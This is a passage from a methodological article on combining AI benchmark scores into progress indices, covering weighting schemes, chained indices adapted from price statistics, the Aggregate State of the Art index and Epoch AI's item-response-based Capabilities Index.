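| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 2 |
| ZeroBench (very hard image questions) | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 7 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 16 |
| MMLU | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 126 |
| GSM8K | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 140 |

As weights, these ratings would make HLE count about 2.7 times as much as MMLU. That seems reasonable for 2026.

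Using CRITIC made very little difference compared with equal weights. It gave the three components weights of 32.63%, 35.74% and 31.63%, and with equal weights HLE would score 0.687 instead of 0.685. The choice of components matters far more. When Zhu and colleagues removed headroom and recalculated, benchmarks moved by 16 places in the ranking on average and by up to 82. Removing adoption moved them by 11 places on average and by up to 66.

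Several details make the ratings less suitable for an index of record scores. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles leaves out the top tenth of results, which includes the records. The 2% threshold adjusts to the range of scores but not to the number of questions. If scores on GPQA Diamond ranged over 20 points, the threshold would be 0.4 points, less than one question adds to a score, so two models that differed by one lucky guess would count as separated. HumanEval, an old programming test, got a perfect 1.00 on this measure with only four models in the data.

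For tests without a maximum score, the headroom depends on an assumed ceiling. Zhu and colleagues set the ceiling at 1.25 times the best observed result, so the best model always scores 80 out of 100 and seems to have 20 points left to gain.

As a check, the researchers compared seven benchmarks that experts widely regard as saturated with five still in active use at the frontier. The saturated benchmarks had an average rating of 0.225, and the active ones 0.605. The ratings therefore agree with common opinion, but this is a weak test, because people largely judge whether a benchmark is saturated or active by its headroom and use. The rankings changed little when the researchers added noise to the scores or removed models at random.

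Anyone who uses such ratings for a historical index also has to calculate them separately for each period. MMLU rates poorly on data from 2025 and 2026, but in 2021 the highest score on it was 60% and it was one of the best tests available. Applying today's rating to 2021 would reduce the benchmark's weight in the years when it was most informative.

### Economic value and expert judgement

People who want to know how AI will affect work may prefer weights that reflect the value of each task:

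$$w_i = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

The difficulty is measuring *v*. Suppose that one kind of task takes up 30% of working hours at $20 an hour and another takes up 10% at $100 an hour. The first counts three times as much as the second if tasks are weighted by hours, but only 0.6 times as much if they are weighted by total pay.

Artificial Analysis publishes six indices for particular professions. Each index weights capabilities by how often they appear in the profession's tasks, so the weights vary between indices. The tasks come from a classification like O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

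| Capability and its test | Strategy and operations | Finance | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows across business software (AutomationBench-AA) | 35% | 10% | 5% |
| Multi-week office projects (AA-Briefcase) | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Subject knowledge (AA-Omniscience) | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Avoiding invented facts (AA-Omniscience) | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Reasoning (HLE-Diamond) | – | 15% | 15% |
| Long documents (GDP.pdf) | 5% | 5% | 10% |

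A model that improves by 10 points on AutomationBench-AA gains 3.5 points in the strategy index and half a point in the legal one. When Artificial Analysis introduced these indices in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led in all six professions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. The other models ranked differently from one profession to the next, so the weights mattered little for identifying the best model but more for ranking the rest.

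How often a task is done is an imperfect guide to its value, since a lawyer may spend only a few hours a year on the advice that clients pay most for. The profession indices also share most of their tests. For example, the indices for lawyers and accountants both give a 15% weight to HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions. Changing the weights also cannot measure a skill that none of the tests covers.

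The company's general index relies more on judgement. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, current since November 2026, averages nine tests in four categories and gives each category 25% of the weight. Individual tests' weights range from 5% for AutomationBench-AA to 15% for AA-Briefcase. The category weights have changed three times in 2026.

| Version | Agents or knowledge work | Coding | Science | General |
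|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1, June | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 and 4.3, September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0, October | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its weights in June to put more emphasis on tasks in which a model acts over many steps. It also removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the frontier models well enough. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, and doubled the share of tests with private questions or answers to 40% to make it harder for developers to tune models for the tests. This is a sensible use of judgement, because no formula based on scores alone can detect that kind of tuning.

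By a rough calculation, such revisions can change the same model's score by a point or two. For Mistral Large 4, the machine-learning author Raschka (2026) lists category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. Equal weights give an average of 26.1, while the June weights would give 27.2 and the September weights 28.1. The categories also changed slightly between versions. For comparison, two points separated the joint leaders from the third-place model on version 4.3.

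The tests change between versions as well as the weights, and together these changes have a large effect on scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index in June and 50 on version 4.3 in September. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced its predecessor. Raschka warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, and he records the version with every score. To chart progress over time, Artificial Analysis uses a separate Progress Index, which it estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing.

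The way a test's scores are scaled also acts as a weight in the index, though a less visible one. Models get a rating on AA-Briefcase from head-to-head comparisons, and Artificial Analysis converts it into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rise of 100 rating points therefore adds 5 points on this test and, at the test's official weight of 15%, 0.75 to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the test's influence without changing its official weight.

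The categories also do not prevent overlap between benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts as coding and Terminal-Bench-Science as science, but in both a model works by typing commands into a computer terminal. Together they make up 25% of the index, so a model that only gets better at using a terminal may score higher in both categories.

### Ranking the models instead

Ranking methods avoid the problem of scales by ignoring the size of score differences. The mean win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins:

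$$W_i = \frac{\sum_{b}\left(\text{wins}_{i,b} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}_{i,b}\right)}{\sum_{b}\left(N_b - 1\right)}$$

Here *N*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of models with a score on benchmark *b*. Zhu and colleagues base their estimates of each model's ability on this measure. It also has hidden weights, because a benchmark with 61 models supplies 60 comparisons for each model, while one with four models supplies only three.

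A Borda count, which comes from voting theory, gives a model one point on each benchmark for every model it beats. If every model has a score on every benchmark, it ranks the models in the same order as the mean win rate.

Under both methods, adding a third model can change the order of two others. Suppose that model A beats model B on three benchmarks out of five, so A leads by 3 points to 2. Now add model C, which comes last on those three benchmarks and falls between B and A on the other two. B now leads by 7 points to 6, although neither A's nor B's benchmark scores have changed.

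*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats benchmarks as voters and models as candidates. It finds that the more the model rankings differ between tasks, the more easily irrelevant changes alter the overall ranking. This holds whether the overall ranking comes from averaging scores or combining rankings. Adding varied tests to cover more skills is therefore likely to make the overall ranking less stable. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that the choice of tasks alone can significantly change which method appears better.

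Rankings show which model leads, but not how fast the frontier moves. If every model gains 20 points on every test, no rank changes. A new model that beats all the others has a win rate of 100% whether its margin is one point or 30. Scaling each score to the best model of its time has a similar effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis does this to compare open and closed models, using four equally weighted benchmarks for each of three eras of language models. The method suits that comparison, but the best model always scores at the top of the scale, however much better it is than earlier models.

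### Fixing the weights and testing the result

Many weighting schemes are defensible, so a builder who chooses one after seeing the trend has wide control over the result. The builder should therefore publish the main scheme before calculating any gains. The scheme should be a rule, such as equal weight for each skill group, because a fixed list of percentages has no weight for a new benchmark. Each yearly gain must use the same weights for the start and end of the year. Otherwise the index can change even when no score has changed.

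The builder should then publish a few alternatives. Statisticians who combine social and economic indicators into a single figure routinely test how much the result depends on their choices. They change the weights, the scale and the averaging method, leave out one indicator at a time, and see which change affects the result most. The same tests work for benchmarks. The next table compares four weighting schemes on the live benchmarks, which were MMLU and GPQA Diamond in 2024 and GPQA Diamond and HLE in 2025.

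| Weights | Gain in 2024 | Gain in 2025 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per benchmark | 25.6 | 18.1 | Slower |
| By headroom | 42.4 | 27.2 | Slower |
| By *s*(1 − *s*) | 36.1 | 16.3 | Slower |
| By number of questions | 2.9 | 28.2 | Faster |

Three of the four weighting schemes show a slowdown, and the exception has an obvious defect. But with only two benchmarks a year, it is unsurprising that the result depends less on the weights than on one benchmark and the choice of scale. Without GPQA Diamond, equal weighting shows a speedup instead, from 2.3 points in 2024 to 30 in 2025. In log-odds, as the previous section showed, the gains in the two years are practically the same.

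Publishing the gain on each benchmark makes this kind of dependence easy to see. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, argues in Interconnects against averaging across an evaluation suite at all, because an average can hide one result that differs dramatically from the rest. A forecaster who needs a single trend can't follow that advice completely, but can report the range along with the average. For these two years, the range runs from a clear slowdown to a clear acceleration, so this panel is not enough to tell whether the pace changed between 2024 and 2025.

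## Linking yearly gains when benchmarks are replaced

No benchmark stayed in the live panel from 2019 to 2026, so the yearly gains come from different tests and have to be linked to form one long series. Statistical offices have the same problem with consumer prices, because shops keep changing what they sell. They usually solve it with a chained index, which multiplies together the growth rates from each period to the next, so the items measured can change between periods.

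### How price indices replace goods

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) updates its basket of goods and services every year. In 2026 it added 27 items, including houmous and alcohol-free beer, and removed 19, including sheets of wrapping paper, which left 760. The basket stays the same within each year so that the index reflects only price changes. Each January, ONS collects prices for both the old and new baskets. It uses the old basket to measure the change from December to January and the new one to measure later changes, so the index doesn't rise just because an added item costs more than a removed one.

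A statistical office could instead use a fixed-base index, which compares every month directly with the first, using only goods on sale in both. The set of such goods shrinks quickly. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025), in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, studied British household purchases of groceries and similar products from 2012 to 2019. By the last month, only 32% of spending was on products that households had also bought in the first month.

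Benchmarks go out of date much faster than the items in the ONS basket, where the 19 items removed were about 2.5% of the total. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the firm had replaced every test in the September 2025 version of its Intelligence Index by October 2026, although Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) remain in newer versions.

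### Two benchmarks over three years

Suppose that an old benchmark has records of 60, 75 and 78 at the end of three consecutive years. A new, harder benchmark appears in the second year and has records of 20 and 30. The formula for a chained index that starts at 100 is

$$I_T = 100\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 + g_t\right)$$

where *g*<sub>*t*</sub> is the average growth rate in period *t* of the benchmarks then in the panel.

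| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old benchmark | 60 | 75 | 78 |
| New benchmark | – | 20 | 30 |
| Average of the available scores | 60 | 47.5 | 54 |
| Fixed-base index, old benchmark only | 100 | 125 | 130 |
| Chained index, new benchmark replaces old | 100 | 125 | 187.5 |
| Chained index, both in the panel after year 2 | 100 | 125 | 158.8 |

The average of the available scores falls in year 2, although the models improved, because the new benchmark is harder. The chained index avoids this by comparing each benchmark only with itself. If the new benchmark replaces the old one, the index rises by 25% in year 2, because the record on the old benchmark went from 60 to 75, and by 50% in year 3, because the record on the new one went from 20 to 30. Whoever builds the index needs the year-2 record on both benchmarks, just as ONS needs January prices for both baskets. If nobody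 tested the best models of year 2 on the new benchmark, the two benchmarks can't be linked.

Growth rates are also biased, because they give more weight to gains from low scores. In the index, the rise from 20 to 30 counts twice as much as the rise from 60 to 75, although it is smaller in points (10 against 15) and in log-odds (0.54 against 0.69). An index based on points or log-odds can link the years by adding the gains instead of multiplying growth rates. Either version would show a slowdown in year 3.

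The same method can join two versions of a published index if at least one model has a score on both. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index and 50 on version 4.3, so multiplying a version 4.3 score by 1.2 gives a rough equivalent on the older scale. Without such a link, comparing published scores across versions is misleading. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 a year later, although OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

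But the multiplier depends on the model. According to datamager, one revision changed scores by 30% on average and by 50% for the most affected model. If both changes are reductions, they imply multipliers of about 1.4 and 2, respectively.

### Chain drift

A chained index can move away from the true long-term change, an error known as chain drift. In *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, Cage gives an example with two goods on which consumers spend equal amounts. Each costs either $1 or $2, and in every period one doubles in price while the other halves. There is no long-term inflation, but the average of the two price ratios, 2 and ½, is 1.25. An index that multiplies these averages shows 25% inflation in every period.

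Drift can be small or very large. Cage estimates that it added only 0.11% to the price change in the main US chained index, using data from 1999 to 2017. In the British data, a monthly chained index showed prices falling by 16% over eight years, while an index that Fox and colleagues built by comparing every month with every other month showed a rise of 2.5%. Stockpiling is one cause of such errors. After a sale, shoppers buy less of a product for a while, so the index gives too little weight to the return to the normal price.

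Record scores never fall, so they cannot bounce, but an index that chains their yearly gains can still drift from a direct comparison of the first and last scores. Suppose one benchmark rises from 20 to 40 in the first year and stays there, while another stays at 20 in the first year and rises to 40 in the second. Both have doubled, so a direct comparison gives 200, with the starting level set to 100. Average growth is 50% in each year, so the chained index reaches 225. If instead one benchmark doubles in both years while the other stays flat, the chained index again reaches 225, but the direct comparison gives 250.

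Averaging logarithms removes this error as long as the panel and the weights stay the same. When the panel changes, a builder can check the chain only against benchmarks that stayed in use throughout, and language models may not have any. Fox and colleagues also found that drift in the more advanced indices they tested was worst in product categories where many goods came and went, which suggests that drift could be a problem for benchmarks too, since they are often replaced.

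Errors in benchmark scores can also build up in a growth rate. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that a price index for AI services, adjusted for the models' benchmark performance, fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. When Zhu removed the benchmarks with signs of contamination, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly change in the index shifted by 0.49 log points. Benchmarks that are good enough for ranking models may therefore give a badly wrong growth rate.

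### The Aggregate State of the Art index

Douglas and Verstyuk applied chaining to all of Papers with Code, which they downloaded on 23 November 2024. Of the 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, which span machine learning, 1,106 had at least ten results. The earliest results date from 1998, and the first improvements from 2004. The Aggregate State of the Art index uses 2009 as its base year because the number of combinations reached 50 that year.

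The calculation starts from the rate of improvement *z* each time a benchmark gets a new record. The formula depends on whether the benchmark reports accuracy or error:

$$z = \frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}} - 1 \quad\text{(accuracy)}, \qquad z = 1 - \frac{e_{\text{new}}}{e_{\text{old}}} \quad\text{(error)}$$

Here *s* is a record accuracy and *e* a record error rate. (The paper defines the old record as the highest result so far in both cases. For an error rate that would be the worst result, so this is presumably a slip.)

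Douglas and Verstyuk then combine the improvements for each day into a growth rate and multiply the daily rates together. They describe six ways to do this. The next table shows the result of each for a day on which two benchmarks set new records. One has 30 results so far and its record improves by 10%, and the other has 5 results and its record improves by 2%. The database contains 1,000 benchmarks, 200 of them added in the last year.

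| Version | Calculation | Growth that day |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weighted | Plain average of the improvements | 6% |
| Activity-weighted | Average weighted by number of results | 8.9% |
| Equal-weighted expanding | Plain average × 2/1,000 | 0.012% |
| Activity-weighted expanding | Weighted average × 2/1,000 | 0.018% |
| Equal-weighted renewing | Plain average × 2/200 | 0.06% |
| Activity-weighted renewing | Weighted average × 2/200 | 0.089% |

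The two simple versions average only over the benchmarks that improved, which makes them almost useless as measures of overall progress. If 100 benchmarks each improve by 5% on the same day, the equal-weighted index rises by 5%. If each improves on a different day, the index rises by 5% 100 times and ends up at about 131 times its starting value.

The expanding versions correct this by accounting for the share of all benchmarks that improved. With equal weights, the number of improved benchmarks cancels out, and the result is a plain average over every benchmark in the database. The 100 separate improvements then raise the index by about 5% if those are the only benchmarks. But abandoned benchmarks are never removed from the total, so they slow the index more as they accumulate.

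Douglas and Verstyuk prefer the activity-weighted renewing version because it prevents obsolete benchmarks from affecting the index indefinitely. Its daily growth rate is

$$\Delta_t = \frac{\sum_i n_i z_i}{\sum_i n_i} \times \frac{k_t}{M_t}$$

where the sums cover the benchmarks with a new record that day, *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of results so far on benchmark *i*, *k*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of benchmarks with a new record, and *M*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number added during the last year. They publish the logarithm of the resulting index, set to 1 in 2009.

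### Computing power and researchers

The index grew roughly exponentially. Douglas and Verstyuk found that it doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, which is growth of 26% to 32% a year. Papers and patents doubled only every ten years, or 7% a year, although patents have grown about as fast as the index since 2012.

To explain these rates, they use a standard economic formula for how capital and labour produce output:

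$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

*Y* is the output of AI research, such as the number of papers or the level of the index. *K* is the computing power of the US stock of computers, *L* is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts in the US, and *A* is productivity. The exponent α sets the weight of computing power relative to people. Its value comes from the accounts of US research companies, not from a fit to the data on AI progress. About 80% of the value these companies produce goes to staff, which leaves 20% for capital, so α is 0.2.

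With α at 0.2, doubling computing power raises output by 15%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%. Douglas and Verstyuk still regard computing power as the main driver of progress because it has grown so much faster than the workforce. If computing power doubles every two years and the number of researchers stays the same, output doubles every ten years, which matches the rate for papers and patents.

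The benchmark index grew three to four times as fast as that. One proposed explanation is that AI took a growing share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. The computing power used to train leading models doubled about every six months over the same period. Five doublings of computing power would then take 2.5 years, close to the doubling time of the index.

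This neat match is weak evidence. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the index, but there are only 14 yearly observations, and any two series that rise steadily will fit each other fairly well. Douglas and Verstyuk warn that the sample is small. Building the index in another reasonable way could also have produced quite a different doubling time.

### What makes the index rise

Whether a benchmark reports accuracy or error can greatly change its contribution to the average. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% is a 5.6% improvement, but the same change reported as a fall in errors from 10% to 5% is a 50% improvement. At low scores, accuracy gives the larger gain. A rise from 5% to 50% counts as 900% in accuracy and 47% in errors. Log-odds would avoid the problem, because the gain is the same size whether a benchmark reports accuracy or error.

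Douglas and Verstyuk intend the preferred index to rise when new benchmarks appear, but their formula for *z* gives no value for a benchmark's first result, which has no earlier record to compare with. A new benchmark tends to start from a low score, so its early gains are large in relative terms. It also increases *M*<sub>*t*</sub>, which reduces the contribution of every other improvement. With equal weights, a new benchmark speeds up the index if its relative gain in the first year is greater than the index's growth rate, which is about 30%. GPQA Diamond, which rose from 38.8% to 87.7%, would speed up the index, while a benchmark that rose from 70% to 80% would slow it down.

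Because of the division by *M*<sub>*t*</sub>, the index grows about twice as fast if researchers create half as many benchmarks as before but set exactly the same records. It can also grow exponentially forever even if no benchmark improves after its first year. If every new benchmark gained 30% in its first year and nothing afterwards, the index would double about every 2.6 years.

Busy research areas raise the index mainly because they set more records. The activity weights have an effect only when several benchmarks improve on the same day, since a single benchmark's weight cancels out of the average. When records do coincide, the weights raise the index if the busier benchmarks improve more, as in the table's example. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, users supplied a significant part of the Papers with Code data based on their own interests, so a field with keen volunteers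 may look more active in these counts than it is.

How researchers divide a field into benchmarks also matters. Papers with Code treats each Atari game as a separate benchmark, so one paper about a game-playing program can set many records at once. Douglas and Verstyuk mark a day on their chart when 15 benchmarks improved, and they give the Atari game Star Gunner as an example.

### Language models since 2019

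The index provides little information about language models in particular. Douglas and Verstyuk label ten jumps on their chart with one benchmark each. Three are Atari games, four involve images or video, and only three involve language (grammatical parsing, machine translation and WikiSQL). In the 2022 data that Ott and colleagues cleaned, language accounted for about a third of the language and vision benchmarks.

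The data also end just before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and Papers with Code closed the following year. Douglas and Verstyuk found that the index had grown faster in recent years, which is still some evidence against a general stall in machine learning before o3. But faster progress in image recognition or game playing could produce the same result even if language models were not improving any faster.

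The next table applies the method to language alone, using the five language benchmarks from the earlier calculation. Like the equal-weighted expanding version, it averages over all the live benchmarks in each year. It treats every score first as an accuracy and then as an error rate. The last row gives the average gain in log-odds for comparison. The 2026 figures cover only part of the year.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
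|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in accuracy | 1.2% | 7.9% | 8.6% | 19.7% | 64.3% | 173.9% | 22.4% |
| Chained index, 2019 = 100 | 101 | 109 | 119 | 142 | 233 | 638 | 781 |
| Share of errors removed | 9.8% | 10.4% | 13.8% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 41.2% | 27.4% |
| Chained index, 2019 = 100 | 110 | 121 | 138 | 220 | 333 | 471 | 600 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.32 | 0.51 |

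All three measures show much faster progress from 2023 to 2025 than from 2020 to 2022, though part of the jump in 2023 again comes from dropping SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE. They disagree about what happened next. Measured by accuracy, progress in 2025 was 2.7 times as fast as in 2024. Measured by errors, it was slower, and in log-odds it was about the same. (Using GPT-4's 86.4% as the 2023 record on MMLU would move the peak in errors removed from 2023 to 2024, but 2025 would still be slower.)

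Almost all of the growth in accuracy in 2025 comes from HLE, where the record rose by 341% from an artificially low start. Without HLE, accuracy would have grown by only 7% that year, and the chained index would have ended 2025 at 249 instead of 638.

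## Estimating model ability and benchmark difficulty together

HLE distorted the chained index because a growth rate ignores how hard a benchmark is. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty in a single calculation, without linking yearly gains or choosing weights.

### Item response theory

The method comes from school testing. Suppose two pupils each get 70% on different exams. Their marks alone do not show who is better, because one exam may be harder. If other pupils sat both exams and did much worse on the second, the second exam is harder, and the pupil who got 70% on it is probably stronger. Item response theory is a statistical method that uses this reasoning to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together.

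The ECI uses the S-shaped curve from the example of the three artificial tests, with a slope that can differ between benchmarks:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here *s* is the expected score as a fraction, *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. In the artificial example, the slope was 0.1 and the abilities and difficulties were given. Epoch AI has only the scores and must estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes from them.

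The original method uses individual questions ("items"), and the formula gives the chance that a pupil gets a particular question right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the approach behind the ECI, applies the formula to average scores on whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable. However, a benchmark's average scores may not follow the curve. If half of its questions were very easy and half very hard, models over a wide range of ability would all score about 50%.

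### Comparing two models through a third

Suppose model A has a score only on benchmark X, model B only on benchmark Y, and model C on both.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | – |
| Model B | – | 60% |
| Model C | 90% | 30% |

Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty:

$$C - D = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1 - s}$$

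With a slope of 0.1 on both benchmarks, the comparison takes three steps.

1. Model C scored 90% on X, which puts it 22 points above X's difficulty.
2. Model C scored 30% on Y, which puts it about 8 points below Y's difficulty. Y is therefore about 30 points harder than X.
3. Model A is 4 points above X's difficulty, and model B is 4 points above Y's. B is therefore about 30 points more able than A, although both scored 60%.

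The result depends heavily on model C. If C had scored 95% on X instead of 90%, the gap between A and B would be 38 points. The gap also depends on the slopes, and would be only 24 points if Y had a slope of 0.2. With real data, many models usually connect two benchmarks, and errors in their scores partly cancel out.

### How Epoch AI calculates the index

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses Bayesian statistics to find a range of plausible values for each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty instead of a single best estimate. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so it does not assume that newer models are better.

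1. Convert all scores to a scale from 0 to 1, and move any below 0.001 or above 0.999 to those limits.
2. Keep only models with at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.
3. Take a trial set of abilities, difficulties and slopes, calculate the expected scores, and measure how probable the actual scores would be.
4. Repeat this for thousands of trial sets, and collect them in proportion to how plausible they are.
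5. Rescale each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.
6. Report each model's average across the sets, with a 90% credible interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of values.

Step 3 requires an assumption about how far scores scatter around their expected values. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which allows only values between 0 and 1, and sets its standard deviation to

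$$2\sigma\sqrt{s(1 - s)}$$

where σ is the benchmark's noise level, which Epoch AI also estimates. If σ is 0.1, scores typically miss their expected value by 10 percentage points when that value is 50%, by 6 points when it is 90% and by 2 points when it is 99%. This makes sense because a score near 100% has little room to vary.

A benchmark with few scores gives little information about its own slope and noise. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much slope and noise usually vary across benchmarks and pulls uncertain estimates towards typical values. It makes almost no prior assumptions about model abilities and benchmark difficulties.

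The rule in step 2 excludes models whose ability Epoch AI could estimate only very roughly. If a model scores close to 0% or 100% on everything, its scores show that it is very weak or very strong, but not how weak or how strong. The rule could become a problem at the frontier, since a model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would be excluded until harder ones appeared.

Step 5 is necessary because the scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 20 points to every ability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Two anchor models fix the scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Zero is still arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not twice as able as one at 80.

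The anchors have no uncertainty by definition, so the other intervals show uncertainty about a model's position relative to them. Epoch AI lists 90% intervals for models released up to the summer of 2026, including these:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
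| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The interval for GPT-5.1 is very narrow, partly because the model is close to the GPT-5 anchor. Intervals widen again for the strongest models, because they are further from the anchor and fewer benchmarks are hard enough to test them.

Old values can also change, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new data arrive. An earlier table, based on 1,123 scores, listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 142.5 with a large allowance for reasoning, while the newer table lists it at 146.9. Some of the difference may come from how Epoch AI combines results from different settings. Anyone studying a trend should therefore take all values from the same version of the index.

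### Steep and shallow benchmarks

Epoch AI explains the slope using two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
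| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A rise of 10 ECI points in ability adds 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 20 on WeirdML. A plain average of gains would therefore show faster progress in years when the panel included ARC-AGI. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, models would take about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

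A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty has a shallower curve than one whose questions are all about equally hard, and it stays useful for longer.

### Which benchmarks count most

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the method "difficulty-based task weighting". Models get a high rating if they do well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. The weights come from the fitted curves and differ from model to model.

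For a single model, the approximate weight of a benchmark follows from the formulas above:

$$w \propto \frac{\alpha^2\, s(1 - s)}{\sigma^2}$$

A benchmark gets more weight if its curve is steep, its noise is low and the model's expected score is close to 50%. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) was the best-performing weight in the artificial example, but the index also accounts for differences in slope and noise. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses the same three properties (slope, difficulty and noise) to plot how precisely a score on each benchmark measures ability.

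The next table applies the formulas to WeirdML and ARC-AGI, assuming a noise level of 0.1 for both. The error is the approximate standard error, in ECI points, of an ability estimate based on each benchmark alone.

| Model's ability | WeirdML, expected score | WeirdML, error | ARC-AGI, expected score | ARC-AGI, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 5.0 | 50% | 1.9 |
| 155.4 | 69% | 5.4 | 89% | 3.1 |
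| 165.4 | 83% | 6.7 | 98.5% | 7.9 |
| 175.4 | 92% | 9.1 | 99.8% | 22 |

For a model at 145.4, ARC-AGI is much more informative than WeirdML and gets about seven times its weight. For a model at 175.4, ARC-AGI is nearly useless, and WeirdML gets about six times its weight. A saturated benchmark automatically loses influence on the ability estimates of the strongest models but still helps place older and weaker ones, so nobody has to decide when to drop it.

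Epoch AI says that results on harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability, but this holds only for models strong enough to score well above zero on them.

The choice of benchmarks still matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Five similar mathematics tests would therefore still count separately, as they do in a plain average. Wrong answer keys also remain a problem. The curve rises to 100%, so if errors in the key cap scores at 95%, models that reach the cap look less able than they are.

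### How well the method works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested an earlier version of the method on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the paper's five authors work there. The earlier version estimated 253 independent quantities, about one for every five scores, by minimising the squared differences between expected and actual scores. It did not use Bayesian methods.

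The formula predicted scores fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. The typical error over all scores was about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to place a model roughly. But an error of that size on one benchmark could easily hide several months of progress.

In one robustness check, the researchers dropped benchmarks at random and recalculated the index 100 times. The median yearly rise at the frontier was 0.54 units on the paper's scale, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full data. In 95 of the 100 runs, the rise was between about 0.43 and 0.64, so the choice of benchmarks can change the estimated pace by about a fifth in either direction. This is much more stable than the five-benchmark averages, where removing GPQA Diamond turned a slowdown into a sharp acceleration. Changing the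 anchor benchmark or the minimum number of scores per model also made little difference to the estimated abilities.

Another check compared the estimated abilities with an independent measure, METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimated abilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores and a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to capture something that carries over to other tasks, although some of the agreement is expected because newer models do better on both measures.

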